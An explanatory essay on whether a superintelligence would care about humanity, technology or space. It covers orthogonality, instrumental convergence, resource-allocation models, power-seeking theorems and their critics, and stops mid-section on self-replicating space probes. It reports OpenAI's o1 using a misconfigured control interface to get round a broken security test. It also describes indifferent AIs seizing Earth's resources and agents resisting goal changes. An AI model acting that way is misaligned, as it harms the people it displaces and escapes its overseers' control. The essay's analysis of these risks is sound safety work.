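# Whether superintelligent AI would be obsessed with humanity, technology or space, or indifferent to them

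## The question, its terms and how an agent divides its resources

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including planning and research. People disagree about what, if anything, would interest such a system. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, expects it to find a world with humans more interesting than a world without them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on neural networks, expects it to head for space. He argued in a keynote described in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* that AIs will notice that most resources lie beyond Earth's thin biosphere and will expand to places where humans cannot follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence would use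 up the Earth without caring about it either way.

Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky both expect a superintelligence to seek energy and matter beyond Earth, but they disagree about what would happen to the planet in the meantime. Musk's claim concerns what a superintelligence would find worth contemplating rather than what it would spend resources on. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because each side uses words such as "interested" and "indifferent" differently.

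### Goals and resources

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it helps achieve a final goal. Someone saving for a trip wants the money instrumentally and, perhaps, the trip for its own sake. "Wants" is used here in a minimal sense. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) infers a system's preferences from what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states. In this sense, a machine that keeps steering the world toward more paperclips wants paperclips, whether or not it feels anything.

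The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that great intelligence would not by itself push a system toward any particular final goal, such as wisdom or benevolence. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis depends heavily on his narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Many people would call the man irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and so highly intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted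 to be stupid would not remain intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents could exist and implies nothing about how likely each one is. Bostrom separately guesses that a system that only wants to calculate digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. That guess looks less safe than it did in 2012, because language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and denies that orthogonality applies to language models at all. He argues that they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge, and that without those values they could not tell what is relevant to a task. This is a decent argument that present training does not pick goals at random. It seems weaker as an argument against orthogonality, because Heylighen also holds that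 a language model takes its goals from whatever the user types. A system that pursues many different goals with equal skill is fairly close to what Bostrom had in mind.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. Omohundro (2008) gave an early version, in which even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety unless its makers took special care. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares have proved a version for a simplified world of separate regions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) regards this theorem and several others as too dependent on their assumptions to give the general claim more than limited support.

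Bostrom counts time, space, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work) as resources because mature technology could turn them into nearly anything, including computers, living things, backup copies and fortifications. Their usefulness therefore depends on what the owner knows how to do. Uranium ore, for example, was of little use in 1800. An agent's *budget* is its energy, matter, computing and time combined, and a *budget share* is the fraction of it that goes to one object. Combining the four is crude, since an agent can turn energy into computing far more easily than it can recover a lost year, but it is good enough for comparing large shares with small ones.

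Humanity, technology and space play different roles in how an agent divides its resources. Most resources are in space, and technology makes them usable, so an agent that devoted a lot to rockets or research would reveal little about its final goals. Humans are only a minor resource, although Bostrom points out in a footnote that they too consist of matter. If an agent still devoted a lot to humans once machines did all the work better, that would be strong evidence about its final goals.

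### Indifference, interest and obsession

An agent is *indifferent* to a thing when none of its final goals depends on that thing. It would value two worlds equally if they differed only in that thing. It may still use, study, protect or destroy the thing in pursuit of other goals.

An agent is *interested* in a thing when at least one of its final goals depends on that thing. The interest can be of any strength. It can also be hostile, since an agent that has eliminating a thing as a final goal is not indifferent to it.

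An agent is *obsessed* with a thing, or fixated on it, when a final goal about that thing leads the agent to devote most of its resources to it, and most of any small increase in those resources. If x is the amount devoted to the thing and R is the agent's total resources, then x/R and dx/dR are both above one half. The cutoff at one half is a convention. Resources devoted to a thing include those used to make, keep, guard and study it.

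The condition about the margin excludes agents that devote most of their resources to something only because they have little. A family that spends 70 percent of its income on food is not obsessed with food, because if its income doubled, most of the extra money would go elsewhere. The condition about final goals excludes things an agent wants only as a means to something else. A general who puts most of the army's money into trucks wants them for what they help the army do.

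People often confuse what an agent thinks about with how it uses resources. Thinking takes computing, but a superintelligence might think about humanity in great detail with a tiny share of its computing power, and might dismantle a planet with routine machinery while thinking about something else. In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, Schmidhuber predicted that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in other superintelligent AIs, much as politicians are interested in politicians and frogs in frogs. He may be right, but his forecast is about attention and leaves open who would get resources such as sunlight. Close attention to humans also wouldn't show that an AI has a final goal about them, since an AI without one might have good reason to think about little else while humans can still switch machines off.

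The share of its budget that an agent gives humans also doesn't determine how much they receive in absolute terms. In the keynote that TelecomTV reported, Schmidhuber mentioned that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An agent that owned the Sun's whole output and granted humans one billionth of it would therefore give them more light than the planet gets today, so a share that sounds contemptuous could be generous. An AI with a single data centre, on the other hand, might devote 90 percent of its budget to people and give them very little.

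The most consequential mistake is to assume that an AI indifferent to people would not harm them. Schmidhuber told BCG that people are smarter than ants, take no great interest in them and do not set out to kill them, and that ants remain plentiful. This is true, but people also pour foundations over ant nests, and ants do well largely because humans leave so much of the world fit for them. Soares also assumed indifference when he spoke on the podcast Clearer Thinking, but he forecast the opposite outcome. He said that if AIs do not care about people and turn the world's resources to their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The two men disagree about how much an indifferent AI would take. According to Mohseni, an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything humans have leaves them where they were, whereas an AI that outbids them for land, energy and materials makes them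 worse off even without a war.

An AI that cares about humans also won't necessarily be good for them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote to accompany their book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI that edits humans to suit its own taste and then preserves them. Humans might prefer that such an AI had no interest in them, but it is interested in them by the definition above.

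### Four agents

The paperclip maximiser, a standard example in this literature, has one final goal, which is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It is obsessed with paperclips. It might also devote vast resources to research, mining and space probes, for long periods perhaps nearly everything it has, while remaining indifferent to both technology and space. It would abandon both at once if it found a way to make more paperclips without them. It is also indifferent to humans, however closely it watches them while they can still interfere.

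An agent that wants only to cover one distant planet with a perfect display of minerals might keep gathering resources from elsewhere after finishing the display. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use outside matter to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. A single self-copying probe would be enough to start the harvest, so even tiny gains could justify the effort. He extends the argument to an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, which could keep checking forever that it really had made 32. Guarding and checking a thing count as devoting resources to it, so the mineral collector would be obsessed with its planet. The argument assumes that the agent has no better use for the resources and no relevant reason to avoid gathering them. A mild preference for leaving other places alone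 might be enough to stop the expansion.

An AI historian of Earth wants to know what happened there for the sake of knowing it, so it is interested in humanity's past. Living people matter to it as witnesses and as carriers of old DNA, but once it has recorded them thoroughly they may not matter at all. If they keep building over the archaeological record, they become a nuisance. "Interested in humanity" is therefore too vague to predict an AI's behavior without knowing which facts about humanity its final goal depends on. A curious AI might want people to exist or only want to know about them, so its curiosity alone is not a reason for comfort. Whether the historian is obsessed depends on when it would be satisfied. It could finish if it wanted a finite list of facts, but a wish to recompute every possible course of human history could use any amount of resources.

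The system whose goal is human approval is the hardest of the four to classify, because that goal is easy to misdescribe. If its final goal is high ratings in a log file, it is indifferent to humans, who are only the current means of producing ratings. If its goal is for every living person to approve of it sincerely, it is interested in humans, and the goal has a ceiling of about eight billion approvals. If its goal is as much approval as possible, the easiest way to get it may be to build an immense number of minds that approve of it. Such a system would be obsessed with humans, or with creatures resembling them, in a way that few people would call kind.

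### Dividing a budget

Suppose an agent has a budget R. It devotes H to humans and S to everything else it values, so that H + S = R. To maximize total value, it keeps moving resources toward whichever use gains more from the next unit.

The outcome depends on the shape of the goals. With a *linear* goal each further unit of resources adds as much as the last, so that the billionth paperclip is as good as the first. With a *satiable* goal each further unit adds less, until more adds almost nothing. Economists often represent this with a logarithm, which gives the same gain for every doubling. Starting from one unit, the first doubling costs one unit and the thirtieth costs more than 500 million. (A logarithm never goes completely flat, so it is a slightly generous stand-in.)

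An agent with two linear goals might value each unit of resources used for humans at 1 and each unit used for paperclips at 1.01. It loses 0.01 in value for every unit it moves from paperclips to humans, so it devotes nothing to humans, even though it cares about them 99 percent as much. Similarly, an investor choosing between two equally safe accounts that pay 4.00 and 3.99 percent puts all the money in the first.

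If an agent has two logarithmic goals, it values an allocation at w·ln(H) + v·ln(S), where H is the amount of resources that goes to humans, S is the amount that goes elsewhere, and w and v are the weights on the two goals. The next unit adds w/H if it goes to humans and v/S if it goes elsewhere. These are equal at the best split, so the shares are proportional to the weights. If the weights are 1 and 999, humans get 0.1 percent of the budget, whatever its size. This model seems to underlie the common inference that an AI that cares slightly about people will give them a slight share.

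The mixed case behaves differently again. Let the value be a·ln(H) + b·S, satiable for humans and linear for the rest. The next unit adds a/H with humans and b elsewhere, so the agent funds humans until a/H = b and then stops. Humans receive H = a/b, and R has dropped out of the answer. (If the whole budget is smaller than a/b, they receive all of it.)

| Budget R | Humans receive: both goals linear, humans worth less per unit | Humans receive: both goals logarithmic, weights 1 and 999 | Humans receive: logarithmic for humans, linear for the rest, a/b = 1 |
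|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 (0.1%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 (one millionth) |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 (0.1%) | 1 (one billionth) |

In the last column, the share falls from 0.1 percent to one billionth, but humans lose nothing. If one unit is all the sunlight that reaches Earth, the amount in the bottom row is still less than the Sun's total output.

The same agent would look quite different if it had few resources. With a budget of one unit it gives humans everything, and with two units it gives them half. Someone who watched it only at that stage would call it devoted to people. But it gives them nothing beyond the first unit, so the definition of obsession has to include a condition on what an agent does with each additional unit.

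If the goal about humans is instead linear and the others are satiable, the agent maximizes a·H + b·ln(S). With a = 0.001 and b = 1, the other goals get b/a = 1,000 units and humans get whatever remains, which is nothing at a budget of 1,000 and 99.9999 percent at a budget of a billion. An agent with the same goals throughout would seem to ignore humans at the first budget and be obsessed with them at the second. The linear goal eventually gets nearly everything whatever the weights are, since they affect only how large the budget must be before that happens.

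Logarithms can make the case for slight caring look stronger than it is, because the marginal value of resources grows without limit as the share approaches zero, so a logarithmic goal with any weight always gets something. Mohseni uses a human payoff without this property. The AI divides one unit of resources and gives humans a share x, which is worth 1 − e^(−sx) to them, where s measures how productively humans use resources. The AI's own goal is linear and yields κ per unit. The AI puts weight α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own goal. Once the AI needs nothing from humans and holds all the bargaining power, it leaves them better off than they were before AI only if α exceeds κ/(κ + s/e).

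With s = 10, humans need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before. The AI must then place a weight on them of 0.21 when κ is 1, 0.73 when κ is 10, 0.96 when κ is 100 and 0.996 when κ is 1,000. An AI that could choose the split would give humans nothing if its weight on them, α, were below κ/(κ + s). At κ = 100 this threshold is 0.91, so even a weight of 0.9 would leave humans with nothing. Mohseni warns that these figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. Whatever the units, the necessary weight approaches 1 as κ grows and s stays fixed.

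Mohseni accepts that growth will make the resources needed to support humans a small expense for an AI, but argues that an AI that cares nothing for them would still have no reason to provide those resources. For an AI that does care, growth helps if s rises as fast as κ, in which case the necessary weight stays at 0.73 however large both become. The humans' allotment is H = a/b. Expansion into space raises R without changing a/b, but better technology can raise b, the value that each unit yields toward the agent's linear goal. If b rises tenfold, the humans' allotment falls to a tenth, and they are as well off as before only if the same technology also cuts the resources needed to support human life to a tenth. Mohseni doubts that technology can keep doing so, since people need land, food and energy, and it can shrink those needs only up to a point.

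The model assumes an agent that maximises a total, which a real system might not do. Tarsney makes a similar assumption but calls it substantive, and is sceptical of the usual arguments that optimisation must produce such agents. Heylighen objects that no physical computer could evaluate all the options against a realistic measure of value. That rules out exact maximisation, but the model only requires a tendency to move resources toward the better return, as a firm does without ever having solved its own optimisation problem. A more serious gap is that the model leaves out rules. An agent with a rule against killing people does not weigh their survival against paperclips, so its refusal does not appear in its budget.

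The model also treats "what goes to humans" as a separate item that humans would be glad to receive. Yudkowsky and Soares think this assumption is the mistake in pinning hopes on an AI that cares slightly about humans. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that an AI with some humanlike preferences would not have the full set of human values at a low weight, to be satisfied after its other goals. Its preferences would act on one another, and a faint wish to preserve people might become a wish to preserve an altered version of them. The arithmetic still holds under this objection, but H may measure resources that go to humans and do them no good.

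### Lives as a threshold good

On the curves above, an agent can give humans a little more or a little less, but keeping existing people alive requires a minimum amount. A person who gets half the food, air and warmth they need does not survive. Some of the resources required scale with the number of people, but much of the total is fixed, because a breathable atmosphere and a tolerable climate serve everyone at once. Economists call this a threshold good, meaning that any resources the agent commits short of the threshold achieve nothing.

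Let T be the amount of resources needed to keep people alive and V the value the agent places on their survival. If each unit of resources spent on its other goals adds the same value, b, the agent keeps people alive when V is greater than b·T, regardless of its total resources. With T and b both equal to 1, lowering V from 1.01 to 0.99 changes the outcome from everyone living to everyone dying.

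If an agent's other goals are logarithmic, whether it keeps people alive can depend on its budget. With a weight of 1 on those goals, giving up one unit out of R lowers their value by ln(R) − ln(R − 1), which is close to 1/R. That is about a thousandth at a budget of 1,000 and a billionth at a budget of a billion. An agent that values human survival at one millionth would therefore let people die at the smaller budget and keep them alive at the larger. An agent with linear goals that places the same value on human survival would let them die at every budget.

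## Why an agent might take resources from things it does not care about

An agent that devotes none of its own resources to humans might still leave them what they already have. Humans now hold most of the usable land, energy and materials on Earth, so an AI would have to take or buy these resources. An agent that cares about humans has a reason not to take too much. People disagree about whether an indifferent agent would have any reason to hold back.

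### From drives to convergent goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, clarify their goals, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His argument assumes only that a system chooses actions for their expected results, not that it feels an urge like hunger.

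Bostrom replaced the psychological term with a definition. He called an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. The definition allows for exceptions. *Basic AI drives*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a site about rationality and AI, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

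Both arguments were informal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned them into a mathematical model, partly to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who expects resources to be so abundant that powerful AIs will leave humanity alone. The paper also responds to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. It argues that someone playing chess against a far better program cannot predict its moves but can be confident that it will win. Similarly, people might expect a superintelligence to gather resources without knowing its plans, because so many different plans involve doing so.

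### A world divided into regions

In this model, the universe has n regions. At each time step, every region is in one of finitely many states, and the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action there.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it can divide among the regions. The resources it commits to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up those resources, return them or add to them. The agent starts the next step with whatever comes back, plus the resources it did not commit.

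When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total score. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, meaning that every possible state of the region gets the same score.

Resources need not be physical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent technology as actions that turn some resources into others and that the agent can take only if it has the right machines or techniques. For example, turning ore into steel might require a furnace. They represent space travel with a rule that the agent's actions have no effect in a distant region until it has obtained and used up whatever the journey requires.

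An action is *null* if it produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that never loses any of the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra ones. A cheap lunch that needs no outside resources is a *free lunch*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of something that eventually makes up for the resources put into it. Their formal definition is stricter, because it allows no loss at any step, and a solar panel leaves its owner with less energy until it has generated as much as was used to make it.

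### What the theorems prove

Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region and its plan takes nothing from there, but the region offers a "cheap lunch", a way to take resources from it using only resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent can add the cheap lunch to its plan and do exactly as well. The agent never has fewer resources than before, so it can still carry out the rest of the plan, and nothing that happens in the region affects its score. So if the original plan was optimal, there is also an optimal plan that takes something from the region.

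So far, the argument shows only that the agent could do equally well by taking resources from the region or leaving it alone. The main theorem shows that if taking them would let an indifferent agent reach a higher total score in the other regions than it could without them, every optimal plan takes some.

Another theorem covers agents that care about the region to a limited extent. Let Δ be the difference between the agent's scores for the region's best and worst states. If the region's resources would raise the agent's total elsewhere above u + Δ, every optimal plan still takes some of them. With u = 100 and Δ = 5, an agent that could reach 106 elsewhere would take resources even if that put the region in its worst state. If it could reach only 104, its choice would depend on how much damage it did by taking them.

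Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their results will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The results are still useful because they show that Tipler would have to argue that taking Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. Pointing out that there is far more energy elsewhere isn't enough, since an agent can collect that energy and Earth's as well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that taking Earth's resources would be a net loss, because a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and the living things on it hold roughly a hundred million more. By those figures, burning the living matter would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, a modest one-time gain compared with using the land and its sunlight.

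The theorems don't determine how much the agent takes. Picking up one useful rock in the Sahara, or buying a tonne of copper at the market price, would count as a non-null action. The agent would take everything only if it kept finding uses for more resources and the region's resources stayed easy enough to obtain.

The paper's worked example, the Bit Universe, meets both conditions. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but it weights each region, and region h, where humans live, has a weight of zero.

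Suppose there are two other regions with a weight of 1, and all three regions start with eight 0s. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn eight of the sixteen bits elsewhere to flip the other eight, and scores 8. If it burns the eight bits in h first, it can flip eight bits elsewhere, then burn four of the remaining eight to flip the last four, and scores 12. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that whenever the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all the bits in h or all but one.

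Even if the agent gives h a positive weight, it burns some of h's bits, sets others to 1 and leaves at most one 0. If the inhabitants wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they would almost certainly lose it. This part of the result depends on the scoring rule, however. An agent that scored h by how many of its bits stayed unchanged would leave h alone if the weight were high enough.

### Testing the assumptions

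The agent in the model finds the best of all feasible plans, which no real system could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model therefore can't show when a limited agent would start to behave in this way. This limitation matters little for obvious opportunities, since a system can notice a power station without searching every possible plan, but it matters more for something as difficult as taking the Earth from people who resist. Limited agents might also have reasons to gather resources that an unlimited one lacks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that such agents would want more computing power and more information about problems that are hard to compute.

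The model also assumes that the agent has fixed goals and cares only about final states, so the main theorem does not cover an agent with a rule against taking what belongs to others. The model places the agent outside its world, so nobody can easily switch it off or retrain it. A real agent that expected its makers to change its goals soon would have less reason to stockpile resources for its present goals, though it might also have a reason to prevent the change.

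Adding up scores region by region excludes some fairly ordinary goals. Suppose an agent wants there to be at least one living planet somewhere. It can't score each planet separately, because the value of life on one planet depends on whether there is life on another. The agent might guard Earth if no other planet had life, but dismantle it if many did. Goals like this would complicate the theorems, but they wouldn't protect a region that none of the agent's goals depended on.

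The model's treatment of rivals is a more serious weakness. If people fight back, taking their resources can use up more than it brings in, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent to trade with humans as long as trade brings in more than force. They think this would stop being true once a machine was much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But each region in the model responds only to what the agent does there, so the model can't represent retaliation elsewhere, such as a threat to destroy a data centre in one region if the agent seizes a mine in another. Such threats could matter a great deal while AI systems still depend on humans or have rivals of similar strength.

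### From useful to catastrophic

Even if resources and power would be useful to an agent, it might not do whatever it takes to get them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, complains that the literature often conflates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

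People usually argue that AI systems would cause a catastrophe because they will be *misaligned*, meaning that their goals will conflict with what their makers intended. Thorstad points out that a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is also misaligned. He thinks a system would cause a catastrophe only if it put far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or valued something else so much that it outweighed everything else. He may underestimate the danger of small errors. If an agent's goals are linear, so that each extra unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last, it will give humans nothing even if it cares about them 99 percent as much as about paperclips.

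Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused for sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the idea that an AI would be too literal-minded to see the problem, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the opportunity, since describing the right choice is easier than making it when it conflicts with another goal.

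Thorstad (2024) criticised the regional model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He finds it plausible that an agent that cared nothing for humanity would treat it badly, just as he grinds coffee beans without concern for their welfare. But he disputes that the model gives any reason to expect such an agent. The weight on region h is an input, and he thinks human designers would naturally make it large. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. However, a large weight helps humans only if the agent also scores region h by something humans want, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares see that as the harder problem.

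One remedy Thorstad suggests is to have the agent estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by γ or γ². Suppose a harmless action is worth 5, with γ = 1, and a ruthless one is worth 1,000, with γ = 0.01. Multiplying by γ reduces the ruthless action's value to 10, so the agent still chooses it. Multiplying by γ² reduces it to 0.1, so the agent chooses the harmless one. But if the ruthless action were worth a million, multiplying by γ² would leave it at 100, and the agent would choose it. In his other version, the agent ignores any action whose γ falls below a threshold. This avoids the problem but still relies on the agent to estimate γ honestly.

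Researchers later tried to prove that power-seeking would be common. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that if an agent's rewards are shuffled at random among the states of a simple world, more of the shuffles favour keeping options open than closing them off. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. Turner's team conjectured that agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

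Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same method of counting, most shuffles now favour entering Dreamland. Either this is a remarkably easy way to make AI safe, or counting shuffles reveals little about what an agent would do. He thinks the second is more likely, because agents do not get their goals by shuffling. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and this isn't a matter of luck, even though there are many worse things he could do to her. This seems right, but it leaves open which goals training will produce.

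The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with randomly selected desires and got a weaker result than Bostrom's. By Thorstad's account, he found only three general tendencies: to keep options open, preserve current goals and leave less to chance. Acquiring resources was not among them. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. A possible objection is that his models are too abstract to include anything much like acquiring resources, so they could hardly have shown a tendency to do it.

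Tarsney gets closer to Bostrom's conclusion by defining power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option expands that set in every direction, an agent with randomly generated goals chooses it with probability 1. He suggests that money, energy and computing might expand the set in this way, though he admits that this requires quite a bit of idealisation. Much of the disagreement over resources is therefore about how generally useful they are.

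Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no ranking of options by power can always predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out any one of them, making the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of any one to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one would rule that one out, since this makes an outcome it likes certain, while the other option gives it only an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes would raise the probability of that outcome, since 1/4 is better than 1/9.

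An agent with near-absolute power, however, could bring about almost any outcome, including its favourite. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world of many powerful actors, where nobody can hope to come close to absolute power and trying to is dangerous. Whether an agent gains by trying also depends on its present situation. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the status quo is worth v, the agent gains by trying only if its chance of success is greater than v. An agent whose status quo is worth 0.99 would need a chance above 99 percent, while one whose status quo is worth 0.1 would accept a chance of 11 percent.

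One agent's power also doesn't have to come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. An AI and humanity could share power this way only if they wanted compatible things or were willing to give way. Two parties usually can't use the same land or energy for different purposes at the same time.

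### Agents with many values

Heylighen rejects the idea of an agent with one goal that governs everything it does. He argues that intelligent agents need many values, which often conflict and whose importance varies with the situation. Evolution gave animals many separate checks, such as the sense of taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. An extreme plan that satisfies one value therefore tends to conflict with others.

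Heylighen argues that no computer could evaluate every option, and he also applies this objection to instrumental goals. A paperclip maximiser that set out to remove every obstacle would have to consider rust, floods, termites, burrowing rodents and much else. If it replaced wooden beams with metal ones to keep out termites, it would have more rust to deal with. He concludes that agents could not converge on goals as broad as power or resources.

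The argument from calculation seems to prove too much, because it would also count against saving money. People save partly because they cannot list everything that might go wrong in the next 30 years. Similarly, acquiring general-purpose resources is a useful shortcut for an agent that cannot work out exactly what it will need.

The argument from plural values is better, but humans are Heylighen's main example of agents with plural values, and they have taken a great deal of land from other species. More values can also mean more uses for resources. Plural values do make complete indifference less likely, since an agent with a hundred values is more likely than an agent with one to have a value that concerns humans. Like Thorstad's objections, this point is mainly about how common indifferent agents would be. It gives little reason to think that an indifferent agent would refrain from taking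 resources.

### Agents that stop at enough

An agent might also stop once it had enough. In 1956 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, proposed agents that *satisfice*, or carry out any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The agent that keeps counting its 32 paperclips has a modest goal, but it is still maximising its certainty of having them. A satisficer that needs to be only 99 percent sure could count them once and stop. The main theorem does not apply to satisficers, because they don't always choose the best plan.

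In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to count on undemanding agents, one of which is that developers would replace them. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some start-up would continue. Companies want systems that can solve hard problems such as curing cancer, and he argues that training systems on harder problems makes them more persistent.

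His example is OpenAI's o1 model. During a security test, the software that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the answer.

This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but an agent can persist at a task without seeking unlimited resources. o1 took an unplanned route to an answer, which is very different from collecting computers it had no use for. Yudkowsky also mentions Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn, but Stockfish acts only within the game and stops when it ends. Companies would not usually want a system to keep acquiring resources after it had finished its work. Still, a task as hard as curing cancer could take vast resources to finish, and some goals that companies care about, such as profit, have no natural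 end. A single developer could also build a system that demands vast resources, even if all the others refrained.

Yudkowsky also argues that goals without limits are simpler than goals with limits on space, time and effort. He thinks that if training produced a jumble of a hundred goals, at least one would probably always benefit from a little more energy. If each goal independently had a 3 percent chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be about 95 percent. One could be enough, since a linear goal gets whatever satiable goals leave over. This is the weakest of his replies, because goals that come from the same training are unlikely to be independent, and the essay gives no evidence that training favours simple goals.

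His more technical reply is that an undemanding agent might build a demanding one. A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its standard, and building a powerful maximiser with the same goal would normally meet it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point. Yudkowsky adds that, for a very lazy agent, building a less lazy one to do the work might take the least effort.

This shows that a satisficer could choose to build a maximiser, but not that it would. A satisficer that wanted 32 paperclips and took the first adequate plan it found would probably buy a box of them. One that had to cure ageing might well find that the easiest way was to build a more capable system.

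The danger grows with the number of decisions, because a satisficer might be unable to stop a maximiser once it had built one. If the satisficer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a maximiser at each decision, it would have about a 63 percent chance of building one within 10,000 decisions. A limit on the resources that the agent and anything it builds may use would rule out a plan to build a maximiser. Simon's threshold applies only to results, so designers would have to add that limit separately and make sure that the agent cared about keeping to it.

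## Space: what it offers and which agents would want it

Whether an agent ever has enough resources is most important in space, because nearly all matter and energy is there. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much power would be available to a civilisation at each scale in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021).

| Source of power | Watts |
|---|---|
| Everything humanity controls today | about 10¹³ |
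| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| All the galaxies within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |

In one second the Sun emits enough energy to run human civilisation at its present rate for about a million years. It contains more than 99.8 percent of the solar system's mass, while Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass. An agent could use mass as building material or as fuel. According to Ord, stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as starlight, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 percent of its mass as light. An agent that could exploit this would get far more energy from a star's matter than from its starlight, though nobody knows how to do the engineering.

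The *reachable universe* consists of the galaxies that a probe launched now could still reach. It has an edge because the expansion of space is accelerating, which will eventually carry distant galaxies away faster than anything can follow. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies, containing 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, lie within that distance. These are less than 5 percent of the galaxies astronomers can observe. A probe moving at a steady tenth of the speed of light could travel only a tenth as far, so it could reach about a thousandth of these galaxies.

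### Eternity in six hours

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send a probe to every reachable galaxy, to show how puzzling it is that no aliens have arrived. They considered only technologies that known physics allows, and assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can do themselves.

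The plan needs a machine that can build copies of itself from raw materials. An acorn does something similar. It weighs about a gram and grows into a large tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne design from 1980.

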